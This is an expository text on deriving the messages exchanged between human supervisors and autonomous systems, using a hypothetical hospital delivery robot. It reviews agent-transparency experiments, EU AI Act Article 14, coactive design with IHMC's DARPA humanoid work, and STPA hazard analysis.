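| Is there time to go round? | 12 minutes remain and the detour takes 9 | There are 3 minutes to spare | In 3 minutes the detour will be too slow |
| Will somebody move the bed? | A porter has an order to collect it | The obstruction is temporary | The corridor should be clear in 6 minutes |
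| Does anyone else need the corridor? | A patient is due in surgery | The patient's bed needs more room than the robot | A waiting robot will be in the way |

The projection column gives a deadline for the supervisor's answer, which the transfer and monitoring rules could not. If L is the time left for the load and D is the duration of the detour, the supervisor has L − D, here 3 minutes, to answer before the detour stops being useful. If the robot has heard nothing by then, it should probably take the detour by default, because waiting longer would leave it only the doubtful gap or the hope that the porter comes on time.

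The last two rows depend on the porters' orders and the operating schedule, which the robot does not have. The list of exchanges based on the division of tasks left these rows out because nobody had listed knowing who else needs the corridor as a task. A designer who starts from the decision finds that the supervisor needs messages from both the hospital's scheduling system and the robot.

### What the system is doing, why, and what it expects

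Endsley and Rodgers studied people who need to understand traffic, but someone who supervises an autonomous system also has to understand the system. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted the three levels for this purpose in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They used "agent" to mean a robot or software that acts with some independence, and "transparency" to mean how well its interface helps an operator understand its intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

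At the first level of their model, the operator receives the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. The second level adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. The third adds what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. The hospital robot might first report that it has stopped beside a bed and proposes to squeeze past. At the second level, it could add that the detour would use up most of the remaining time, and at the third, that it expects to arrive in 4 minutes but may not fit through the gap.

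In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues treated their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They also did not expect transparency to always increase trust. The aim is for trust to match reliability, so an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

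### Experiments on recommended plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

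At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning about things like speed and coverage, and the highest added its uncertainty, such as about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The results in the table come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The bottom row combines the results for correct and wrong recommendations in a ratio of five to three.

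| Participants' choices | Basic plan | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Chose correctly overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Seeing the agent's reasoning helped participants with both right and wrong recommendations, while seeing its uncertainty helped almost entirely with the wrong ones, perhaps because being told what information the agent lacks prompts people to look for it elsewhere. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload. Even with all the information, however, they accepted nearly one in five wrong plans. The supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the experiment could not show what happens when an agent's explanation is mistaken.

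Other experiments in Bhaskara's review found less benefit from the third level. In one, participants rerouted a convoy on an agent's advice. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but the advantage disappeared when it also gave the age of the report. In another, people watching a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers understood the robot best when they saw the outcomes it predicted. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores no longer differed reliably from those of people shown less information.

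These studies defined high transparency differently. A statement that fog may slow a vehicle bears directly on the choice between two plans, but an operator who is told a report's age must still decide how much an hour matters. The amount of information may therefore be less important than whether it answers a question the operator has to settle. A goal-directed analysis identifies those questions.

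### What the reviews and newer experiments find

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it and could step in. The benefits were less clear when people only watched. Only two experiments found a higher workload.

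Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without experience of the job. One of the exceptions was a set of three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. Operators responded faster to faults when information about automatic actions appeared next to the components concerned. They gained no clear benefit from separate displays describing an agent that ran the whole plant, and they detected fewer deviations in the process. The two arrangements differed in more than where the information appeared, but an operator who has to look at another screen to follow the automation can't watch the plant at the same time.

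Later work has included some experienced participants. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the system's transparency affected the navigators' awareness and performance but not their workload.

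Meta-analyses disagree about the average effect of transparency on performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that found a large gain in accuracy and a medium gain in speed. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

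Nearly all these experiments combined explanations with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, asking 142 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, half with a recommendation and half without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw calculated scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had arrived at the scores. Unlike in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, some of the extra information was wrong.

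Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate, and extra information improved accuracy significantly only when it came with a recommendation. But the students were worse at spotting false information when they had a recommendation. They seem to have examined the figures more carefully when they had to reach their own conclusion. So a designer must choose between better decisions most of the time and a better chance that the supervisor will notice a faulty explanation. The form of the request can affect this tradeoff, and experiments on approval screens have tested several forms.

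In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators handle several simulated tasks at once, while automation could take over some of the work when a model indicated that they needed relief. In half the sessions, a display showed the automation's state and reasons. The display increased the aviators' workload, and they understood and anticipated the situation better without it. One possible reason for the difference from earlier results is that Mercado's participants had to judge a recommendation, so the explanation was part of their job, whereas the aviators had other tasks that needed their attention.

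### Displays for situations nobody listed

A list of decisions can only cover the situations its makers thought of. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, started from this limit. Designers cannot foresee every disturbance in a plant, so when an unexpected one occurs, the operator has to complete the design on site and needs to know what the designers knew. They added that the information people need to carry out a procedure is usually not enough for them to notice and correct their own errors.

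They described a plant at several levels. The top level covers its purposes and safety limits, and below that come balances of energy and material, then general functions such as cooling, and finally individual pumps and their location. For any function, the level above explains why it exists and the level below shows how the plant performs it. In an emergency, the operator should usually start at the top by asking whether the plant needs to move to a safer state, and then ask whether other equipment could do the job. The operator can look for the broken part afterwards.

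Operators typically received plenty of information about how equipment works but little about why it was designed that way. They need those reasons when they consider overriding a safety device, because they have to know what it protects against. Rasmussen and Goodstein observed that this knowledge is hard to recover once a plant is running. Companies sometimes had to search the minutes of old project meetings because the engineer who knew the answer had moved to another job.

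Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente later developed this reasoning into ecological interface design. The designer identifies the constraints on the work and draws them, so that people can see how close the system is to a limit. As Chen and colleagues explained, an abstract quantity might determine the thickness or angle of a line. The hospital's display could show the free width of every corridor against the width of a patient's bed. A supervisor would then see that the parked bed also blocks the way to surgery, even if no designer had written a message about that.

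In 2007 Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee gave drivers in a simulator a graphic showing how adaptive cruise control was managing the distance and closing speed to the car ahead. When the traffic required harder braking than the system could provide, drivers with the graphic braked sooner and more consistently. The result supports showing people a system's limits. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen situations, because the experimenters chose the failure beforehand and any designer could have listed it.

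A supervisor with an ecological display still needs messages. The corridor drawing helps only when the supervisor is looking at it, and a supervisor with twelve robots will often be looking at something else. An alarm or a question can draw attention to a problem, and the display then helps the supervisor understand it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made the supervisor's understanding a legal requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists five things the overseer must be able to do, each of which affects the exchanges.

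| Ability under Article 14 | Exchanges it calls for |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Instructions beforehand; status and fault reports during use |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Warnings and training; possibly a statement of uncertainty |
| Interpret the output correctly | Output with enough explanation to make sense of it |
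| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Output that arrives early enough to reject, and an override command |
| Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stop command and a safe response to it |

Three of these abilities concern what the overseer knows and two concern what he or she can do, so the article covers actions as well as information. It leaves most of the timing to the provider, but is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. In most cases, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

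Article 14 does not yet apply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the article will not cover many AI agents, because the law classifies systems as high-risk by their use, for example in education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to agents that are meant to work largely without people.

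More detailed requirements are supposed to come from technical standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. A standard could specify how soon a report must arrive or how a provider should test whether overseers understand it. But Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing the standards could weaken the constraints on agents.

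### The supervisor as a reader

A supervisor may know everything on the list and still have no means of acting on it. The hierarchy by Endsley and Rodgers includes actions such as issuing a clearance, but under each action it lists only what the controller must know first. The method therefore identifies what information must reach the supervisor but specifies much less about the messages the supervisor must send. Endsley and Rodgers also deliberately left out how the information reaches the controller and what happens when there is too much of it. Their final list excludes the controller's own fatigue because it is not part of the outside situation.

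Designers can partly correct this by listing the possible outcomes of each decision and checking that a command exists for each one. For the parked bed, this check leads to the same commands as the division of tasks did. If the screen has no command for the detour, the supervisor can't prevent the medicine from arriving late, even if the screen explains the robot's reasoning well.

Commands can also affect understanding. Vogl and colleagues varied whether the aviators chose to hand a task to the automation or the automation took it from them. Aviators who chose when to hand over kept a much better understanding of the situation, and this effect was larger than that of the display (η² of 0.58 against 0.29, where 1 would mean the factor explained all the variation). Someone who hands over a task presumably has to consider its state first. Vogl and colleagues recommended voluntary handovers,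 with explanations shown on demand or in selected phases of flight instead of permanently.

The machine needs information too. An analysis of the supervisor's goals would show that the supervisor must know which wards are closed, but not that the robot also needs this information. Bhaskara describes a model by Joseph Lyons that partly addresses the machine's needs. In it, the robot and the human share an understanding of who is responsible for what, and the robot tracks whether the human is tired or distressed.

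A designer could repeat the whole analysis for the robot's decisions. That would produce one complete list of what the supervisor needs to know and another for the robot, but neither would show how their decisions depend on each other. The robot can't choose a route until the supervisor has judged whether the bed is about to move, and the supervisor can't judge whether that movement matters until the robot has measured the gap.

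## Deriving the exchanges from how human and machine depend on each other

Coactive design starts from dependencies of this kind. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Coactive Design* as a way to translate teamwork, which engineers find too abstract to build, into interface elements and control software. (This is Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, or IHMC, not the Johnson who reported on the Georgia Tech simulation.) They argued that assigning every task to one party only appears to remove the need for coordination, because a person and a machine often contribute to the same task.

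### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Capacity is everything a party needs to perform an activity competently on its own, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a can of soda must be able to plan a path, open the refrigerator and recognise the can. It must also know where the refrigerator is and have enough charge in its battery. The robot is independent if it has all of these in a given context, and dependent otherwise.

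Dependence in this sense describes one party and one job. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which several parties manage their dependencies in a joint activity. These relationships have to be complementary. For example, a supervisor who answers in full sentences doesn't help a robot that can only process yes or no.

Meeting one dependency can create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way then needs a means of controlling where the dog goes. Adding an exchange can likewise create a need for others, so a designer who adds one has to check what else it requires.

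Some support is required, or "hard" in the paper's terms. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Other support is opportunistic, or "soft", meaning that the party could manage alone but would work faster or more reliably with help. Someone who mentions that it has started to rain is giving soft support. The transfer rule, which sends information to whoever needs it for a task, covers required support but tends to miss opportunistic support because no task strictly depends on it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

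### Enough, not the most

Coactive design sorts the resulting requirements under three headings. Observability means that a party shows others the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means that others can rely on a party's actions when planning their own. Directability means that the parties can influence each other's behaviour, through commands or milder means such as suggestions and warnings.

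Observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions. A robot that can't detect whether its supervisor is at the desk has an observability problem, just like a supervisor who can't see whether the robot has stopped. Observability mostly calls for reports, and directability for commands. Predictability often calls for a prior agreement, for instance about when the robot will ask before it acts.

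Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which all three were lacking. A team of scientists worked remotely through a robot in a desert. They could not watch it carry out their commands, they wondered why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some of its actions.

The designer aims to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships that the team needs. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little, which fits the transparency experiments in which extra details, such as the age of a report, cancelled the benefit of an explanation. The designer can test each message by asking whether it supports a relationship that somebody has decided to keep.

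### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table that the designer fills in from left to right. The first columns break the activity into tasks and subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis. The next column lists the capacities each subtask requires, including what somebody must sense, interpret, decide and physically do. It is therefore broader than the list of information requirements in a goal-directed task analysis.

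The remaining columns show different ways to form the team. Each alternative has one column for the party that performs the task, followed by a column for every party that could support it. In one alternative the robot might perform while the human supports, and in the next they swap roles. The designer then colours each cell, but a colour means something different for a performer than for a supporter.

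| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

A robot that navigates an office without help is rated green as a performer, and one that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is rated yellow. A human who can confirm which object is the mug is rated yellow as a supporter. Red in a performer's column means that somebody else has to provide the capacity, but red in a supporter's column means that the performer must work alone.

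The designer looks along each row of the table for places where one party's strength could make up for another's weakness, or where their abilities overlap. After choosing which of these relationships to support, the designer writes down who must observe what, who must be able to predict what, and who must be able to direct whom. In a later stage, the designer selects mechanisms, such as a screen or a signal, to meet these requirements. One mechanism may meet several requirements, as when a regular progress update also shows that a task is complete. Because each mechanism can alter other relationships, the designer then rechecks the table.

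### Fong's robot and the cardboard cat

Johnson and colleagues built on collaborative control, which the roboticist Terrence Fong developed around 2000 for remotely driven vehicles. In *Robot as Partner*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur described a robot whose range sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is in its way. The robot could wait, perhaps indefinitely, take a long detour, or drive on and risk damage. The hospital robot beside the parked bed has the same options. Under collaborative control, the robot can also send a human a picture and ask whether the way is clear.

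This case makes a short interdependence table. The task is navigation, and the required capacity is interpreting whether an obstacle is passable. The robot performs the task and is yellow, because it sometimes interprets obstacles wrongly. The human is a yellow supporter, because a second opinion makes the interpretation more reliable. If the designer decides to support this relationship, the row yields three requirements:

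- **Observability:** the human must be able to see the obstacle.
- **Directability:** the human's interpretation must be able to change what the robot does.
- **Predictability:** the human must be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds when it is uncertain.

Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur describe an office test in which they put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The robot detected an obstacle with its sonar and stopped, then sent a camera image and asked whether it could drive through. The human answered yes, and the robot went on without delay.

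Each of the system's questions had a priority, an expiry time, and required levels of accuracy and expertise for the person answering. On a scale from 0 to 100, "Can I drive through?" required 50 for both accuracy and expertise. A request to disable the safeguards after a stop for collision danger required an accuracy of 100, while anyone could answer a call for help with stalled motors. The designers rated a novice at 30 for both accuracy and expertise, which would be too low for the question about the cat. When the human was available, the system presented the most urgent suitable question, and it discarded expired questions without showing them.

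If no answer came in time, the robot made the decision itself. This default differs from management by consent, in which the robot would wait for permission, and from management by exception, in which it would announce what it was going to do. Fong and colleagues could use this default because they required the robot to keep itself safe without human help. A robot that could not do so would need a different default, such as stopping.

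*Advanced Interfaces for Vehicle Teleoperation* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2001) describes a complete vocabulary of about thirty messages. The human could send commands and ask questions such as "Where are you?", which the robot answered with a map. The robot could also volunteer information, for example that it seemed to be stuck because its wheels were spinning, and it could modify advice it judged inappropriate. A specification for such a robot therefore needs one more message to report whether the robot followed the advice and, if not, what it did instead.

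In a user study by Fong and colleagues, novices said the dialogue helped them understand the robot's problems. Experts were less satisfied, mainly because they got tired of answering questions. People also gave different answers to the same question and struggled when questions lacked detail, so meeting the observability requirement takes more than attaching a picture.

### The table for a parked bed

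In the hypothetical hospital, a nurse stands near the bed, and the coactive table includes her as a possible supporter. These rows cover the alternative in which the robot performs the task of getting its load past the bed.

| Required capacity | Robot (performer) | Supervisor (supporter) | Nurse (supporter) | Exchanges that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the robot will fit | Yellow: its error is larger than the clearance | Yellow: can interpret a picture | Yellow: can see the gap directly | The robot sends a picture and its measurement, and says how long it will wait. The supervisor or nurse answers. |
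| Know when the bed will move | Red: has no access to the porters' orders | Orange: can look them up | Red: does not know | The robot asks, and the supervisor sends the expected time. |
| Move the bed | Red: has no arms | Red: is at a desk elsewhere | Orange: can push it | The robot asks the nurse, who accepts or declines. The robot checks that the gap has widened. |
| Drive through without touching the bed | Yellow: may drift sideways | Red: the video link is too slow for steering | Yellow: can hold the bed still | The robot signals before it moves. The nurse can stop it with a button. |
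| Plan a detour | Green: has a map | Green: may know which lift is free | Red: has no view of the lifts | The supervisor may suggest a lift. |

Three of these exchanges were not on the list that came from dividing the tasks. The robot contacts the nurse directly, the nurse can stop the robot, and the supervisor can suggest a lift. The earlier list gave the stop command only to the supervisor, but once the nurse puts her hands on the bed, she too must be able to predict and stop the robot's movement.

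Swapping the roles reveals another message. Suppose the supervisor is responsible for keeping the corridors open for patients. The supervisor is yellow as a performer because the cameras do not cover every corridor, and the robots are yellow as supporters because they travel through the building all day. A robot should therefore report a badly parked bed even if it can pass with a metre to spare.

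The table does not produce deadlines or defaults, so the designer still needs the goal-directed analysis for the three-minute limit. The table also does not determine which relationships are worth keeping. A hospital might decide that nurses should spend their time on other work instead of steadying beds for robots, and remove that exchange along with the button.

### Twenty-six teams and a simulated humanoid

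The best-known test of coactive design was the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had 28 powered joints. In three tasks, it had to cross mud, hills and debris; attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve; and get into a car, drive it and get out. Each task came in five versions with details the teams did not know in advance, and a team had 30 minutes for each attempt.

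Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. IHMC, which included Johnson and had based its whole design on the method, won with 52 of a possible 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and MIT third with 34. DARPA had limited the teams' bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, and imposed a network delay of at least half a second. IHMC accepted a bandwidth penalty so that its operator could stay involved. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's. Some lower-placed teams scored better on speed or bandwidth, but IHMC was better at completing tasks after something had gone wrong.

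For the hose task, the team used the table to help decide where to spend its nine months of preparation. The operator could do little about the robot's balance through a delayed link, so the team put much of its effort into reliable walking software. It did not develop software to recognise the hose, because the operator could do this easily. The operator and the robot could each position the hand for grasping, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both.

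The operator marked the hose by dragging a virtual copy of it onto the robot's three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the copy moved away from the real hose in the sensor data. The operator could see the error and drag the copy back. Over the five hose runs, the operator made 34 such corrections. A virtual arm also showed each movement beforehand, turning from green to red if the real arm could not reach the position.

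The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands. The team also kept a more laborious control for individual joints, and would have failed three of the five runs without it. A designer who simplified the screen by removing rarely used commands would have removed the joint control.

### The script that kept failing

IHMC also tried to automate part of the hose task. The team recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot replay it. The attempts failed repeatedly. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. By automating the movements, the team had unintentionally removed an exchange that the task depended on.

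The team then let the operator play the script one step at a time and see each action before it happened. This made the robot observable and predictable, but if a step was bad, the operator still had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step, which added directability.

In the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts per hose run. Half ran without intervention. The operator paused scripts nine times per run on average to check the result, and made seven corrections. Eight of the fifty scripts still failed to achieve their purpose, and the team recovered from all eight.

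These numbers show why recovery was so important. If each script succeeds with probability 0.84, failures are independent, and a run needs all ten scripts to succeed, the chance of a run without any failure is

0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

On those assumptions, a system that cannot recover from failures would complete about one run in six. Real failures may well cluster, but a modest failure rate at each step quickly adds up over a long task.

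The overall win is weaker evidence for the method. IHMC may have had better walking software, a more skilled operator or simply better engineers, and no second IHMC team built a robot by another method for comparison. The method's inventors reported the result themselves, and they acknowledge that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The win does show that a team could beat its rivals by keeping a person closely involved, even under rules that favoured autonomy.

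The three versions of the script make a better comparison, because the exchanges changed while the team, the robot and the task stayed the same. But Johnson and colleagues give no failure count for the earlier versions, and the team kept learning throughout. The colour ratings also reflect the technology of the time. The team believed that hose-recognition software would never match a human, and a designer today would want to check that again.

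### From the Marine Corps to AI agents

IHMC used the method again for its operator interface in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge. According to the thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), coactive design also directly motivated its interfaces, which expert operators use to write a humanoid robot's behaviours, supervise them and adapt them on real hardware.

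Zach (2016), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, applied the method to a planned US Marine Corps reconnaissance unit of four Marines with air and ground robots. Johnson had designed the table for one human and one machine, so Zach adapted it for several of each. He took the tasks from the planning steps that every Marine learns in basic training, and compared missions by Marines alone, by either kind of robot alone, and by mixed groups. The analysis produced a list of requirements for the system and its interface. Zach recommended the method for all future Marine Corps human-machine projects, but the system was still under development and he did not test whether the requirements improved it.

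In a 2022 project at the Naval Postgraduate School, Drake and colleagues applied interdependence analysis to a mission involving a crewed aircraft, the drone it launches and a ground station. They combined it with simulation, which can supply some of the performance evidence that the analysis's coloured table lacks.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) at MITRE, a US non-profit that advises government, wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* for developers who rarely used the published research. Its ten themes include observability, predictability and directability, as well as directing attention and calibrated trust. Developers interview at least three to five experienced people in each role, usually for 90 minutes each, then sort their notes by theme and adapt the guide's general requirements to the system. An interview might reveal that supervisors already learn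 about blocked corridors by phone, which a designer filling in a table alone would not know.

MITRE's guide also defines directability more narrowly than coactive design, in which each party can direct the other. The guide describes humans directing machines, and it states that humans must be able to stop a process, change its course or take manual control because they are ultimately accountable.

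Researchers have borrowed these concepts for AI agents. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) recommends coactive design for people and agents who share changing roles, but describes implementing it as a complex challenge that requires sophisticated models of shared context. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) uses joint activity theory to develop questionnaires about how cooperative an AI system seems. This theory of coordinated work also influenced coactive design.

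The table can also describe an agent's work, such as handling the research leader's correspondence. One required capacity is judging whether she would accept an invitation. The agent is yellow because it can guess from her past replies, and she is a yellow supporter. She must see the invitation and the proposed answer, and her decision must change what the agent sends. She must also be able to count on the agent to ask about invitations, or she will have to check its outgoing mail. The colours are hard to keep accurate because an agent's reliability can change with the wording of an instruction or the release of a new model.

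Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Helping Whom?*, measured whether trained agents cooperate with people. They paired leading agents with human participants in Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. They found consistently low interdependence across the teams, and high scores, which earlier work had treated as a sign of cooperation, were not a reliable guide to teamwork. A designer therefore can't infer from good results that the exchanges are working, because the human and the machine may be succeeding separately. If they are, some of the exchanges may also be unnecessary.

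### Objections to the table

The colours are judgements, and a single colour can cover large differences in reliability. Yellow covers both a robot that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails every third time. In the hospital example, the robot is 70 cm wide and the true width of the gap is between 69 and 75 cm. If every width in that range is equally likely, the robot fits five times out of six. One analyst might colour that yellow, while another might decide that a robot that gets stuck so often needs help and colour it orange. The choice determines whether the supervisor has to answer, because an answer is optional under yellow and compulsory under orange.

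Designers can reduce this problem by writing a success rate and the test conditions in each cell. When no data exist, they can still treat a colour as a hypothesis and test it with a prototype, which is how IHMC discovered what its script was missing. An untested table has much the same weakness as the older lists of what humans and machines each do better.

Tables also grow quickly. If each of n parties could perform a task while the others support it, there are n alternatives with n columns each, so every required capacity needs n² ratings. A full table for the parked bed, with five rows and three parties, needs 45 ratings, and adding a porter raises the number to 80. Zach's tables for one type of mission fill 24 figures. Designers can make the tables smaller by grouping identical robots under one role and leaving out alternatives that nobody would use. They also have to redo ratings when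 the context changes, because a robot rated green in an empty corridor may be rated yellow during visiting hours.

Supporting several alternatives has further drawbacks. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short later account of the method, uses the table to trace the possible workflows through a task. If either of two parties can provide each of five capacities, there are 2⁵ = 32 workflows. This variety helped IHMC recover from failures, but the human and the machine must both know which workflow they are following. A designer who supports many alternatives should therefore add a message that states who is currently doing what. Fong and colleagues also warned that adapting its interactions makes a system harder to validate, because testers have trouble reproducing failures.

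The language of teamwork can also blur who is in charge. Fong's *Collaborative Control* (1999) described the robot as a peer, with the human no longer always "in charge", and treated the human as an imprecise and limited source of information. Fong and colleagues later clarified that the robot still follows the human's higher-level strategy, and noticed that dialogue could lead users to personify the robot. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites critics who argue that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems and give machines credit that belongs to people. It also cites research in which humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

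That last finding counts against adding support wherever two cells are yellow. A second opinion improves a decision only if the performer can tell when to follow it, so designers should test the pair against each party working alone. The worry about authority is easier to address, because the method works without the word "teammate". The table has no column for who is responsible for a result or whose instruction prevails in a conflict, but a designer can add one. For example, the column would show that the nurse may refuse when the robot asks her to move the bed. Zach left authority among machines for future research, but the question arises when two delivery robots meet at the same gap.

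A column for consequences would be harder to fill in. The colours rate how well each party can perform or help, so a robot gets the same yellow for misjudging an empty bed as for misjudging one with a patient in it. Some accidents also involve no weak capacity. Even if the robot drives perfectly and the supervisor's instruction is clear, the robot can still carry linen from an infectious ward into one for newborns because the instruction arrived a minute after the ward's status changed.

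## Deriving the exchanges from how harm could occur

Designers can start with a possible accident, such as a robot taking infectious linen to newborns, and work back to the messages that would prevent it. An exchange is necessary if its absence, error or delay could let a hazard arise. Each message then has a reason and often a deadline, because it must arrive in time to prevent the harm. Designers can also rank messages by the severity of the harm they prevent, placing those that prevent an infection above those that prevent a cold lunch.

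The best-known method of this kind is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. In their handbook for the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In a flight simulator at the University of Graz, missing feedback led pilots to keep breaking the pedals, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The best solution was to add this feedback rather than buy stronger pedals.

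### The four steps

Analysts begin by listing losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The hypothetical hospital might list four hazards:

- A robot touches a person or an occupied bed.
- A robot blocks a route that a patient needs.
- A robot carries contaminated items into a clean ward.
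- A load arrives too late to be useful.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing the system as a whole. "Camera failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on the list, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "robots must not carry contaminated items into a clean ward." A second constraint is that if a robot does so anyway, staff must find out and isolate the load.

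The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of each controller and what it controls. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. In the hospital, an infection-control team closes wards, the supervisor directs the robots, and each robot's software controls its motors. Every controller, human or machine, has a process model, which is its estimate of the state of the thing it controls.

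Analysts can derive the feedback a controller needs by examining its responsibilities. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skids. For the hospital robot, the same reasoning leads to the message about closed wards that was already derived from the division of tasks.

Drawing the diagram can already expose a flaw, such as two controllers who can send conflicting commands to the same machine. In the hospital, the nurse may press the robot's stop button just as the supervisor tells it to proceed, so the designer has to decide which command prevails.

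Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. They take each command and look for situations in which one of four things would lead to a hazard:

- nobody gives the command;
- somebody gives it;
- somebody gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. A complete entry names the controller, the type, the command, the situation and the resulting hazard. The situation must be the real one, such as "while the ward is closed". The analysts cover the controller's beliefs in the final step, when they explain why the unsafe action might happen.

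A controller may have a wrong process model because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the controller misinterprets it. For example, the wheel speed can briefly read zero during anti-skid braking. The brake controller may then treat the aircraft as stationary and fail to brake. The analysts also consider correct commands that get lost or have no effect.

### The command "proceed"

Suppose the supervisor can answer "proceed" to the robot beside the parked bed. This command permits the robot to drive through the gap, and the permission lasts until the robot is through or the supervisor withdraws it. The table gives one unsafe action of each type.

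| Type | Unsafe action by the supervisor | Wrong belief behind it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not send "proceed" when the robot would fit and a patient on the way to surgery needs the corridor | Nobody needs the corridor soon | The scheduling system warns the supervisor when a patient is due to pass a waiting robot |
| Given | Sends "proceed" to a robot whose gap is too narrow | The picture on the screen comes from this robot, when it comes from another | Each question has its own number, and the robot rejects an answer with a different one |
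| Too late | Sends "proceed" after a visitor has stepped into the gap | The picture shows the corridor as it is now | The picture shows its age, and the robot checks the gap again before moving |
| Continued too long | Leaves the permission in force after the robot has halted halfway and a nurse has begun to move the bed | The robot is already through | The robot reports when it is through, and the permission lapses if it halts |

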